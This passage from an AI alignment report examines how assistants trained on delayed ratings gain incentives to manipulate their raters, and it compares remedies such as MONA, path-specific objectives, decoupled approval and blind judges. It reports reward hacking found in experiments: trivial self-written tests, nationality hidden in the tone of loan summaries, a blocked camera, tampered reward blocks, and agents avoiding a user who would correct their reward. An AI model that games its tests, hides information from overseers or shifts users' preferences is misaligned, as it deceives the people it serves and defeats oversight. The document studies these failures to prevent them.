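A second, less obvious problem with initial reward is that an agent that obeys only the person's earlier self can still do best by changing the person.

The example comes from Parfit. He writes that between the ages of 7 and 24 he most wanted to be a poet, and that he wanted to be one even if he later stopped wanting it. He then lost the desire without deciding that poetry mattered any less. Parfit thinks most of us would find it hard to believe that the old desire gives him a reason to write poems now.

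Carroll and colleagues add an AI assistant and an unhappy outcome to Parfit's version. Their Derek longs to be a poet but isn't doing anything about it. His assistant could motivate him, but once he lives as a poet, he will dislike it.

Suppose the ambitious Derek gives 10 points to each year spent as a poet and none to any other year. Over twenty years, pushing him into poetry earns 200 points under initial reward, and leaving him alone earns nothing. The Derek who lives those years gives each of them −10, a total of −200, but the objective doesn't count his scores. The agent is rewarded for giving him the life he once wanted, and the change in him is a side effect. Ignoring someone's later preferences removes the reward for deliberately changing them, but also any penalty for acting against them.

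The table compares all eight objectives on three of the cases. In Bob's case, a system can turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob and Diana start in their original states, and the system has more than two steps.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Nudges her |
| Final reward | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry | Nudges her |
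| Initial reward | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Leaves her alone |
| Natural-shift reward | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Leaves her alone |
| Constrained reward | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone |
| Myopic reward | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Leaves her alone |
| Privileged reward | Depends on the chosen Bob | Depends on the chosen Derek | Depends on the chosen Diana |
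| Unambiguous desirability | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone |

Every objective except privileged reward, where someone makes the choice by hand, treats Bob and Diana alike, because Carroll and colleagues gave the two cases exactly the same numbers. Many people would let the trainer nudge Diana but would not let anyone convert Bob, and a formula based only on the scores and the transitions cannot make that distinction.

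One objection is that the numbers leave out how Bob and Diana feel about being changed. Carroll and colleagues accept that their model can express such feelings only indirectly, and suggest letting people score the change itself. But they doubt that anyone could collect every morally relevant fact as scores, and this doubt seems right for an assistant that talks to millions of people about all kinds of subjects.

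### How much is approval worth?

Parfit offers a reason to side with the later judge. If someone drops a desire because they have changed their mind about what is worth wanting, they can rationally ignore the old desire. He thinks we must give priority to the values we hold now, since we can't sincerely treat values we consider worthless as equal to our own. By this argument, a customer who has really been persuaded that resolution doesn't matter can ignore their earlier desire for 8K.

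But Parfit makes an exception for changes that are a corruption, and says that judgement often gets worse with age. Many poets, he says, make worse and worse selections in successive editions of their *Selected Poems*. Presumably each of them preferred the latest edition. If so, their approval was no evidence that their judgement was still good, and a delayed rating is no better as evidence of the rater's judgement.

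Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) describes another way approval can mislead. The fox in the fable can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, meaning a want that has shrunk to fit the available options without the person choosing or noticing the process. He distinguishes it from deliberately training oneself to want less, and from learning by experience. One sign of an adaptive preference is that it tends to reverse when the options come back, whereas a preference learned from experience usually lasts.

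This suggests a check on the customer who stopped caring about 8K after the assistant kept mentioning how little was available in it. If they are shown a good 8K set with plenty to watch and immediately want one again, their contentment was mostly resignation, and the assistant shouldn't get credit for it. But if the wish doesn't return, the customer hasn't necessarily learned anything, since a gambling habit, which nobody would call learning, can also survive any number of offers of other hobbies.

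If later approval is unreliable, a developer might ask for consent in advance. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) explains why this can't settle everything either. Paul argues that before having a first child, people can't know what it will be like for them, and that the experience may also change what they care about. They therefore can't work out beforehand how good the result will be by their own standards. Paul suggests they decide instead whether they want to find out. Similarly, a client starting therapy may be able to agree to the process but not to judge the person they will become.

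Few of the changes in this report's examples are that profound. Anyone can imagine not caring about 8K, so an assistant that shifts this preference without asking can't justify it by saying the customer wouldn't have understood the question.

### Looking at the process

Nora Ammann's workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023) argues that AI systems must avoid both causing illegitimate value change and preventing legitimate change. Alice's assistant did the first, and reward lock-in does the second. Ammann judges legitimacy by how a change happens, whatever values the person ends up with. Her main criterion is how far the person directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Alice could have stopped ordering fast food at any time, but she had no chance to stop the soothing because she didn't know it had a purpose.

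*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four features that could make manipulation measurable: an incentive to influence the person, intent, covertness and harm. None of them is enough alone. Measuring harm, for instance, requires someone to decide which changes are bad, and the process was supposed to avoid that question. The more promising tests are whether the influence works through reasons, whether the person knows about it, and whether the system intended it.

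**Reasons the person can inspect.** A tutor who shows a pupil a proof gives them something to check, unlike one who rewards agreement with praise. Some definitions of manipulation accordingly require that the influence bypass rational deliberation. That condition covers some influence that doesn't seem clearly manipulative, such as a moving story, or graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body, which may add no information. It also misses cases where someone misleads by selecting true facts. Telling a person about recent plane crashes, all of them real, can be enough to keep them from flying. They can confirm that each crash happened and still be misled, because they can't inspect the information that was left out.

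**Disclosure.** Carroll, Chan and colleagues distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion by whether the person is aware of the influence. Someone who is aware of it has been persuaded if they meaningfully assent and coerced if they don't, while manipulation requires at least some ignorance. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, point to the guilt trip as an exception, since a person may see what a reproachful message is doing and still give in. A companion app that tells its user how lonely it will be without them applies this kind of pressure openly.

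It is also unclear what a system has to disclose. People may not know how it chooses its replies, how developers trained it, or even that it is there. Asking them whether they noticed any influence is not a reliable test, because the question itself prompts some of them to say yes. Disclosure gives people a chance to refuse influence, but it does not make that influence small. In Kalla's field experiment, open persuasion worked far better than stealth.

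Carroll, Chan and colleagues say that a system intends an effect if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. One definition they review, which borrows from criminal law, requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause the result, and benefited from it. Foresight is hard to establish for a language model, because nobody can simply read off its expectations about the world. Researchers could instead change the situation so that influencing the person no longer benefits the model, and see whether the behaviour stops.

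*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that intent could also be inferred from the aims of the designers, the product or the user, or replaced by a standard of foreseeable effects, as in negligence law. The foreseeability standard seems the most useful of these for delayed ratings. A company that trains an assistant on customers' satisfaction after sixty days of contact can foresee that some of that satisfaction will come from changing the customers, whether or not the model has anything that counts as a plan.

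Intent distinguishes a pattern of influence from an accident, but it doesn't distinguish a tutor from a manipulator, because both intend to change people. Some researchers would count all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues reject this because it would include a program that orders maths exercises to help pupils learn more, and because people can ask to be influenced. They suggest asking people directly how they want to be influenced. For example, Facebook could ask its users how much time they want to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of how their habits have changed.

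Asking people both before and after a change is a better test than asking only once. The tutor's pupil says yes both times. Alice says no beforehand, and Derek says yes beforehand but no afterwards. Diana is a hard case because she refuses beforehand and approves afterwards. A cautious trainer would have to wait to nudge her until she had asked for nudges on a better day. The method has limits. A platform that earns money from attention has little incentive to ask beforehand, and the answer people give afterwards can be distorted in all the ways Elster describes.

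### A cap on change, and a patient who recovers

A different approach is to leave the kind of influence aside and limit the amount. *Constructive Alignment*, presented at a workshop in January 2026 and published the following month, does this with its two limits on preference shift, which it measures against a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \Delta(t) \leq \delta_{\max} \text{ for all } t, \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta(t) \leq B.$$

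Here $\theta_t$ is the person's preferences at time $t$, and $d$ is a distance measure. The first limit, $\delta_{\max}$, applies at every moment, and the second, $B$, is a budget for the whole period.

This approach is attractive because nobody has to decide which preferences are better. A company could set the limits before release and an auditor could check compliance, if someone found a good way to measure preferences.

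In the formula, $\delta_{\max}$ limits $\Delta(t)$, the distance from the baseline on a given day, although the text presents it as a limit on speed. It would therefore stop slow drift as well as sudden jumps, whereas a speed limit would compare each day with the one before and let small nudges through. The formula also compares averages, so a system that was equally likely to push someone five points one way or the other would have an average shift of zero and would pass.

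A larger problem appears when everybody wants the change. Suppose a patient's desire to drink is 9 out of 10 and would stay there without help. An AI-supported treatment lowers it by 0.1 points a day for seventy days, to 2, where it stays. Let $\delta_{\max}$ be 4 points and $B$ be 300, where one point of distance for one day counts as 1.

The treatment breaks the first limit on day 41. If the developer dropped that limit and kept only the budget, the treatment would break it on day 78, about a week after the patient had reached her goal, and each further day of sobriety would add 7 to the excess. A treatment that worked for 35 days and then failed, with the desire climbing back to 9 as fast as it had fallen, would never move the desire more than 3.5 points from the baseline and would use 122.5 of the budget. The failed treatment would therefore stay within both limits, while the successful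 one would break them.

Raising the budget only postpones this, because a lasting change adds to the sum every day and, however small, eventually exceeds any fixed budget. That helps against an assistant that slowly wears down its customers' standards, but an assistant that helps someone recover from addiction would also exceed the budget, because recovery is supposed to last.

*Constructive Alignment* concedes that a baseline of no intervention is insufficient when a person's existing path contains serious harm, such as addiction. It also allows other baselines. The comparison could be a human tutor for a teaching program, or a competent addiction counsellor for the patient. A treatment that works about as well as the counsellor's would then stay close to the baseline and pass. The cap can still work with these baselines, but what counts as legitimate now depends on which baseline is chosen.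 A shop could choose a pushy salesperson as the baseline for its assistant, and hardly any of the assistant's influence would then count towards the cap.

The proposal has other conditions besides the cap. One requires the person to endorse the whole course of events at the end. The contented Alice would endorse it, so this condition has the same weakness as final reward. A more helpful condition is that the system must not increase factual errors in the beliefs on which the person's preferences rest. The assistant broke this condition if it soothed Alice by leading her to underestimate the risk to her health, however pleased she was, but not if it soothed her by correcting exaggerated fears.

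The patient's treatment passes the process tests however large the change, provided that she asked for it, knows how it works and can leave. This is a reason to use a cap mainly for changes that nobody requested, where a large shift is a good cue to investigate. Her right to leave still needs some thought, because a craving may lead her to ask to stop during a bad week. She could settle this in advance, for example by agreeing that a request to stop takes effect only after two days and a talk with her doctor. If Alice had made the same arrangement about fast food, her assistant would have had a legitimate way to respond when she changed her mind, but it would still not have been allowed to change her mind for her.

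## Which changes to training remove the incentive?

An agent trained on later ratings gains from influencing the people who give them, whether or not the influence is legitimate. Developers can penalise particular kinds of influence, as with the penalties on preference shift in recommender systems. They can also change the training so that influencing the judge no longer raises the agent's reward. Every known method still leaves the agent some way to raise its score through influence, and most lose part of the benefit the developer hoped to get from waiting for later ratings.

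One example is enough to compare the changes to training. On day 0, a customer asks an assistant for a television with 8K resolution and buys one on its advice. The customer talks to the assistant every day and rates it on day 60.

### Short horizons with approval that looks ahead

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) divides reward hacking into two kinds. In single-step hacking, one bad action earns a high reward. In multi-step hacking, two or more actions together earn a high reward that none of them would earn alone. Telling the customer that a 4K TV is 8K is single-step hacking if the rating follows immediately. Selling them the 4K TV and then spending weeks persuading them not to care about 8K is multi-step hacking.

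Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA) removes the incentive only for the multi-step kind. Ordinary reinforcement learning picks the action $a$ with the highest sum of current and expected later rewards:

$$\arg\max_a \Big( r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\Big] \Big).$$

MONA drops the later rewards and puts an overseer's judgement in their place:

$$\arg\max_a \big( r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a) \big).$$

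Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, which estimates how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn plans that take weeks, but only if the overseer can recognize how each step helps when the agent takes it.

In ordinary training, the agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, because its action affects them and they count towards its total reward. Farquhar and colleagues prove that under MONA it has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval. It can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about what it is doing now.

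The researchers compared the two kinds of training in three environments. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but ignored how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary training taught the model to write the same trivial test ten times. When asked for code that sorts a list, it tested only a list already in order and wrote code that returned the list unchanged. Its training score was high, but its code did badly on thorough tests that it had not written. The model trained with MONA had a lower training score but wrote better code.

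In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the "correct" decision matched nationality every time and matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time. With 1 point for a match and −1 for a mismatch, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary model exceeded this by hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries, which were gloomier about English applicants than about Welsh ones with identical finances. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application did not change its score.

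In the third environment, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in for double the reward. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) used the data released with the original experiment to calculate how often each agent cheated. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time. The MONA agent never cheated and completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

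In the two language-model tests, both kinds of training used the same rewards, so the shorter horizon must account for the difference. But each test had only two steps, far fewer than in sixty days with a customer.

### Why MONA can't use the outcome

MONA's protection depends on the overseer judging an action without seeing what it led to. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan environment by basing approval on results instead of the overseer's opinion. A separate, frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the summary's approval depended on how that decision scored. The horizon was still one step, but the model went back to hiding nationality in the summary's tone, because this steered the frozen copy towards decisions that scored well.

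They cite this result against hindsight feedback in general, including the simulated hindsight of Liang and colleagues. They would rather rely on foresight and find other ways to deal with single-step hacking. Their objection applies only when the outcome measure rewards something the designers don't want, as the loan data was built to do. In the simulated shop, the measure was the customer's true utility, so an assistant that learned to steer customers towards a high score did them no harm. A real rating on day 60 is more like the loan data, since the customer's preferences and memories may have changed by then.

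However, by giving up the outcome, MONA goes back to ratings that rest on a prediction, which delayed evaluation was meant to correct. For a television, this makes sense only if the overseer knows more than the customer. A reviewer with the manufacturer's specifications would catch a false claim about 8K on day 0, but a reviewer of career advice has no equivalent document to check.

In the customer example, such a reviewer would read each of the assistant's replies the day it was written and decide whether to approve it. Training would not use the day 60 rating. The assistant would then gain from belittling 8K on day 20 only if the reviewer approved of the remark that day.

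The reviewer's instructions matter, because a perceptive reviewer who is asked to predict the customer's rating on day 60 will notice that belittling 8K raises it and will approve. Farquhar and colleagues describe the same problem with prediction markets, whose traders might spot the hidden nationality in a loan summary and bet on a high reward. It is safer to ask the reviewer whether the reply helps the customer get what they asked for. The developer also can't retrain a model of the reviewer on the assistant's own day-60 results, because that would bring back the long horizon, much as repeated retraining did for YouTube's recommender.

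A compromise is to train the agent on results over a horizon of several steps and use approval for everything after that. In versions of Camera Dropbox where blocking the camera took more boxes, the horizon could be longer without the agent cheating. If wearing down a customer's preference takes six weeks, a developer might likewise train on the first week's results, which would reveal a broken screen or a late delivery. But nobody knows in advance how long persuasion takes, and some customers will be easier to persuade than others.

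MONA also rules out good strategies that the overseer can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts took for a blunder but which turned out to be brilliant. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, whose potential for harm they considered limited.

Good approval is also hard to automate. Heath replaced the perfect overseer in Camera Dropbox with simple learned classifiers. The best agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and an agent this poor at pushing boxes has little opportunity to cheat. The result is therefore almost no evidence about whether learned approval is safe. One of the classifiers also predicted cheating directly, which requires labelled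 examples of cheating, whereas MONA is attractive mainly because it works when nobody can recognise the cheating.

### Holding the judge at a baseline

The next method keeps the outcome in the score and removes the agent's effect on the judge. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start from a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. In the television example, one path runs from the assistant's action to the outcome (the television in the living room) and then to the rating. Another runs from the action to the customer's state of mind and then to the rating. They call the customer's state of mind *delicate*, meaning that it is hard to say what it should be and that deliberate pressure on it can easily do harm.

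Let $S_a$ be the outcome after the assistant takes action $a$, and let $Z_a$ be the customer's state of mind after the same action. Ordinary training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(S_a, Z_a)\big].$$

A path-specific objective instead maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(S_a, Z_{\bar a})\big],$$

where $\bar a$ is a default action, such as saying nothing about resolution. The outcome is the one the assistant really brought about, but the judge is the customer as they would have been after the default. The path through the customer's mind no longer connects the action to the reward, so the agent has no incentive to use it.

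Suppose the customer would rate an expensive 8K TV 4 out of 5 and a 4K TV 2. After two months of the assistant remarking on how little there is to watch in 8K, the customer would rate the 4K TV 5. Ordinary training favours the 4K TV with the remarks, because it gets a 5 and the 8K TV gets a 4. The path-specific objective scores the 4K TV at 2 regardless of the remarks, so it favours the 8K TV.

The baseline can come from a simulation of how the customer would develop under a trusted policy, from a rule about how such customers usually change, or from the customer's state at the start. Farquhar and colleagues consider simulation the most principled option and treat the others as approximations.

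The paper illustrates the effect with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. An agent with a path-specific objective is scored as if the person were still on the path, so it takes the long way. But if the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short way. Adapting to changes like this is useful, but it carries a risk for the customer. If the developer resets the baseline to the customer's current state each day, and a remark accidentally weakens the customer's wish for 8K, the weaker wish becomes part of the next day's baseline, and the assistant may then act on it.

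In the simulated news site of Krueger and colleagues, path-specific objectives slowed the drift in readers' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. The drift continued because people in that simulation always become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their interests. Removing an incentive protects people only if they are *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to harm them. Farquhar and colleagues consider stability hard to prove and point out that it is an unstated assumption of several earlier methods.

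The larger difficulty is computing the score. No experiment can produce a customer who owns the television the assistant recommended but thinks as they would have without the assistant. Outside a simulation, the developer has to guess how such a customer would rate the television. The developer must also decide which parts of the customer count as delicate. If all of the customer's beliefs count, the assistant gets no reward for teaching them something true about 8K, so it has no more reason to explain 8K honestly than to mislead them.

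### A reward function fixed before the action

A simpler baseline is a standard written down before the agent acted. Everitt and colleagues analyse agents that judge predicted futures by the reward function in force when they choose. If $\Theta_t$ is the reward function in force at time $t$, an ordinary agent choosing at time $k$ maximises the sum of $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$ over later steps, whereas this agent maximises the sum of $R(S_t; \Theta_k)$. Changing the reward function later therefore doesn't raise this agent's current estimate of its score.

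A change to an agent's reward function can affect what the agent does later, and agents may differ in whether they plan for that. In the grid world of rocks and diamonds, an agent that anticipates its own later behaviour avoids the user who would correct its reward function, because the correction would make it stop collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if its current reward function will always guide it doesn't avoid the user or seek out the tiles that change its rewards, and it accepts a correction if one comes.

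In the customer's case, the developer could store a checklist on day 0 requiring an 8K television that costs under $2,000 and fits the alcove. On day 60, the score would depend only on whether the television met those requirements, so changing the customer's mind, clouding their memory or making returns a nuisance would not affect it. This guarantee holds only if the reward function depends solely on the state of the world. Adding "and the customer is happy with it" to the checklist would restore the incentive for every form of evaluator shaping.

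A fixed checklist has the same faults as initial reward because it ignores what the customer learns later. The developer could let the customer revise the list and use an assistant that neither resists nor encourages revisions. But an assistant that optimizes only for the current list may leave the customer in a poor position to change it, for example by recommending a non-refundable set.

Everitt and colleagues also consider a counterfactual reward function, the one the user would have ended up with if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. The reward function can therefore change as the user's preferences develop, but the agent may ignore a real change of mind if it predicts that the change wouldn't have happened under the harmless policy.

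None of these versions protects the information that the reward function receives. In another grid world, the agent sees only nearby squares and can add fake diamonds to its own view. A fixed reward function counts the fakes. Similarly, a checklist that relies on the assistant's order log will record an 8K television if the assistant wrote one there. A possible remedy is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world, since an agent that has faked a diamond still needs to know where the real ones are. This requires interpreting those beliefs correctly, which is hard to do for a language model.

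### Approval for an action the agent didn't take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) begins with an assistant that regularly asks its user for a satisfaction rating and learns to make the user easier to satisfy. The paper's solution separates the action that affects the user from the action that the user rates. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, $a$, and asks for approval of the other, $k$. Training then makes $k$ more or less likely according to the answer.

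Let $\delta$ be the user's honest approval of an action, and let $c(a)$ be the amount by which carrying out $a$ inflates whatever rating comes next. In ordinary training on approval, action $a$ earns

$$\delta(a) + c(a).$$

With decoupled approval, action $k$ earns on average

$$\delta(k) + \mathbb{E}_a\big[c(a)\big].$$

The inflation is now the same for every $k$, so it can't make one action look better than another. Suppose honest help deserves a 6 and flattery a 3, but flattery puts the customer in a mood that adds 4 to their next rating. Without decoupling, flattery gets a 7 and honest help gets a 6. If the agent flatters half the time and the ratings are decoupled, both ratings rise by 2 on average, to 8 for honest help and 5 for flattery.

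The researchers tested this in a 3D game where the agent collected apples. The game stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push.

| Training signal | Games with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
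| Reward the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The figures are averages of two training runs, and the approval came from a program that could already play the game well. Most of the improvement came with the switch to approval and a one-step horizon. Agents trained that way tampered when they came across the blocks but didn't go looking for them. Decoupling lowered the tampering rate to that of an agent with nothing to gain from tampering, which presumably bumped into the blocks only occasionally, by accident.

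Uesato and colleagues also tried penalising an ordinary agent whenever a trained detector flagged tampering. The agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time and still tampered in 84% of games.

The proof assumes that tampering inflates all ratings equally. Putting the customer in a good mood may come close to that, but changing the customer's preferences usually doesn't. If the assistant convinces the customer that 8K is pointless, proposals to recommend a 4K set get better ratings while proposals to recommend an 8K set get worse ones. Uesato and colleagues call actions that raise their own ratings in this way "self-aggrandizing", and accept that such actions break the guarantee. The researchers suspect that the method may still help if, at each step, the agent is unlikely enough to take such an action.

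Another reason decoupling fits badly with a sixty-day wait is that the customer would have to rate advice the assistant never gave, about a television they never bought. They could say on day 0 how the proposal sounds, but they would have no outcome to report on day 60. Decoupled approval therefore relies, like MONA, on a prediction of how the advice would turn out.

### Judges the agent has never met

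The hypothetical customer in a path-specific objective owns the recommended television but has never spoken to the assistant. A developer can't create this person, but can show the television to a judge who has never spoken to the assistant. On day 60, the judge would receive the customer's original request, the model number, the price, a list of what else was on sale and a report on the television's condition. The judge would not see the conversations, the assistant's summaries or the customer's rating.

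The judge must not see the assistant's account. The frozen model in the loan experiment was also a stranger, because training never changed it, but it read the summaries, and their tone was enough to steer it. A judge who sees only the television can't be misled by the assistant's explanation that every broadcast looks soft on a large screen. This judge also has no deposit to lose and feels no gratitude for an apology on day 59. The judge can also score the purchases of customers who stopped using the assistant, so the assistant can no longer raise its average score by driving away dissatisfied customers.

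The judge lacks knowledge of the customer. The request may say "8K" because a friend recommended it, when the customer wanted films to look good from across the room. Much of what people want never gets written down. The customer may hate the fan noise, or may have moved to a smaller flat in week three and be delighted with a smaller set. The judge would also mark the assistant down if it had honestly explained that 8K wasn't worth the money and the customer had agreed.

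The developer could let the judge interview the customer, but by day 60 the assistant has had two months of conversation in which to influence the answers. An interview on day 0 avoids this and collects more than a checklist would, but the judge wouldn't learn about the smaller flat. The judge therefore has to rely on wishes that may be out of date or that the assistant may have shaped. This matters little for a leaking roof, because nearly all owners want the same thing, but it matters a great deal for therapy, where the client's own view of their life is much of the outcome.

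Hiding the conversation from the judge also hides any wrongdoing in it. If the assistant frightened the customer into buying an excellent television, the judge sees only that the television is excellent. Over thousands of scores, the assistant will also learn what such judges reward, even though it never meets one. Changing the judges regularly prevents it from exploiting one person's quirks, but not from exploiting a weakness most judges share, such as being impressed by a well-known brand.

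### Using them together

Combining these methods can restore the incentive. If a developer adds a day-60 score to MONA, even one from an incorruptible judge, the agent can again earn reward in any earlier reply by affecting what that judge sees. The developer could limit this by applying the day-60 score only to the day-0 recommendation and training the later replies on a reviewer's approval alone. The agent would then earn no direct reward for altering the order log on day 30. The original recommendation would still get undeserved credit if the log were wrong, so the judge should get the model number from the manufacturer or the set itself.

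That arrangement suits purchases and repairs, where a stranger can check most of what matters. For advice about a career or a friendship, a stranger can't tell how well things turned out for that person, so approval given on the day may be the better choice, even though it relies on prediction.

| Method | Preferences | Beliefs and memories | Circumstances | Outcome indicator | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
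| Short horizon with approval (MONA) | Closed for slow changes | Closed for the customer; the reviewer can still be misled | Closed for later ratings | Closed for later records | No learning from outcomes |
| Path-specific objective | Closed if the baseline is right | Closed if the baseline is right | Closed only if the baseline includes them | Open | Requires a model of the customer without the assistant |
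| Reward function fixed in advance | Closed | Closed | Closed | Open | Ignores what the customer learns |
| Decoupled approval | Open when the change favours particular actions | Open when the change favours particular actions | Closed if all ratings rise equally | Closed if all ratings rise equally | Raters judge advice that no one received |
| Independent judge | Closed if the wishes date from day 0 | Closed | Closed | Open unless the judge inspects the outcome directly | Misses unstated wishes and real changes of mind |

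## How can a developer tell whether a delayed score was influenced?

No change to training prevents every way an agent can influence its later scores, so a developer who relies on delayed scores also needs a way to check them. A customer whom the agent served well and a customer whom it merely won over may both give it 8 out of 10, so the developer has to compare the score with something the agent could not have changed in the same way. The developer has to prepare some of these comparisons before the agent meets its users.

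Suppose a company has built an assistant that helps people run their home heating. It talks to each household daily for about sixty days, adjusts the boiler's timer and logs the savings. The company recruits 400 households to test whether the assistant works better than a timer app that doesn't hold conversations.

### Before the assistant starts

An interviewer, not the assistant, asks each household what it wants and how it would judge success. One household might want a bill at least 10% lower, with the bedroom at 18°C by seven in the morning. The company stores the answers where the assistant can't read or edit them.

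The interview may itself change people's ratings, because someone who names a target may then watch the thermostat more closely and judge more strictly two months later. Survey researchers call this panel conditioning, and they can check for it by questioning people who were not interviewed earlier. The company could recruit extra households, skip their first interview and compare their later ratings with those of the original households. *Identifying Panel Conditioning with Refreshment Samples* (2026) analyses such comparisons, which may give only a range of possible effects when some of the original panel have dropped out.

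The company then assigns 200 households at random to the assistant and 200 to the app. If people could choose, those who like chatting to software would pick the assistant and might rate anything more generously. With random assignment, a mild winter, a rise in fuel prices and ordinary changes of mind affect both groups alike. The comparison group therefore serves as the inaction baseline, but only if the system it uses doesn't influence people too. If the company had compared two versions of the assistant that flattered people equally, the flattery would have raised both ratings and the audit would not have detected it.

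### What to collect on day 60

The company asks each household for a rating from 0 to 10 on a day that the assistant can't predict. It then shows people their answers from day 0 and their meter readings, and asks for a second rating. If ratings fall much further in the assistant's group than in the other group, that group's first ratings were probably based on false beliefs or altered memories.

Outside judges score the same outcomes on the same scale. They see the goals from day 0, the room temperatures and the bills, but not the household's rating, the conversations or the name of the system. Their scores could also serve as a training reward, but here they serve only as a check.

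AI judges need the same blinding as human ones. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports tests in which language models favoured answers labelled as recent over those labelled as old, and answers attributed to an expert over those attributed to a language model. Their written explanations rarely mentioned the labels, so a developer who read only the explanations would have missed most of the bias.

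The company also gets gas readings from the energy supplier, whose meters the assistant can't access, and compares them with the assistant's log. It counts how many households in each group answered the survey, since the average score rises when dissatisfied people drop out.

| Comparison | Influence it can reveal | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Goals on day 60 and goals on day 0, in each group | Changed preferences or memories | People learned what they really need |
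| Ratings before and after people see their records | False beliefs or altered memories | People are bad at remembering bills |
| Households' ratings and blind judges' scores | Changed preferences, beliefs, memories or circumstances | Households know things the judges can't see |
| The assistant's log and the supplier's meters | Indicator tampering | The log and the meters cover different uses of gas |
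| Share of households answering in each group | Loss of dissatisfied people | People lost interest once their problem was solved |

### A worked audit

Suppose the audit produces these invented results.

| Measure | New assistant | Timer app |
|---|---|---|
| Households that answered, out of 200 | 124 | 160 |
| Average rating | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| Average rating after seeing the records | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Blind judges' score, all households | 5.9 | 6.1 |
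| Blind judges' score, households that answered | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| Blind judges' score, households that did not answer | 5.2 | 6.1 |
| Fall in gas use, from the supplier's meters | 6% | 7% |

A developer who looked only at the ratings would release the assistant, because its lead of 0.8 is too large to be explained by chance. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2, the margin of error is about 0.5 either way.

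The blind judges scored the assistant 0.2 lower than the app, with a margin of error of about 0.4. This doesn't show that the assistant is worse, but it makes a real improvement of 0.8 very unlikely, at least in anything the judges could see.

Some of the disagreement comes from which households answered. The judges put the assistant 0.2 ahead among households that answered. It falls behind overall because the households that didn't answer had done badly, but only in the assistant's group.

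Showing people their records halves the assistant's lead, from 0.8 to 0.4, which suggests that many of them had misjudged their savings. Suppose the assistant's log gives average savings of 12%, twice the figure from the meters. The assistant may have been quoting the log to its users for weeks. The discrepancy doesn't prove tampering, though, because the assistant may have estimated savings from the timer settings and left out the gas used for cooking and hot water.

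The judges' scores for the same households could explain about half of the remaining 0.4. The rest might come from a change in what people want, from gratitude, or from a real benefit that no meter records, such as fewer arguments about the thermostat. With groups of this size, a difference of 0.2 might also be due to chance.

### Trimming bounds

The meters kept running, so the judges could score even the households that never answered the survey. For advice about a career or a friendship, the developer may know nothing about the people who left, and has to consider how much their missing ratings could have changed the result.

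Lee (2009) developed a method for this problem in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, while studying Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people. Only people with jobs have wages to compare, and the programme affected who had a job. The employed people in the programme group could therefore differ from those in the control group, even though evaluators had assigned applicants at random.

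The method assumes that dropout runs in one direction. Here, that means every household that answered after using the assistant would also have answered after using the app. On this assumption, 62% of households would answer with either system and another 18% would answer only with the app. The second kind make up this share of the app users who answered:

$$p = \frac{0.80 - 0.62}{0.80} = 0.225, \qquad 0.225 \times 160 = 36.$$

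Removing those 36 households would leave two comparable groups of 124. The developer can't tell which households they are, but can calculate the two extreme cases.

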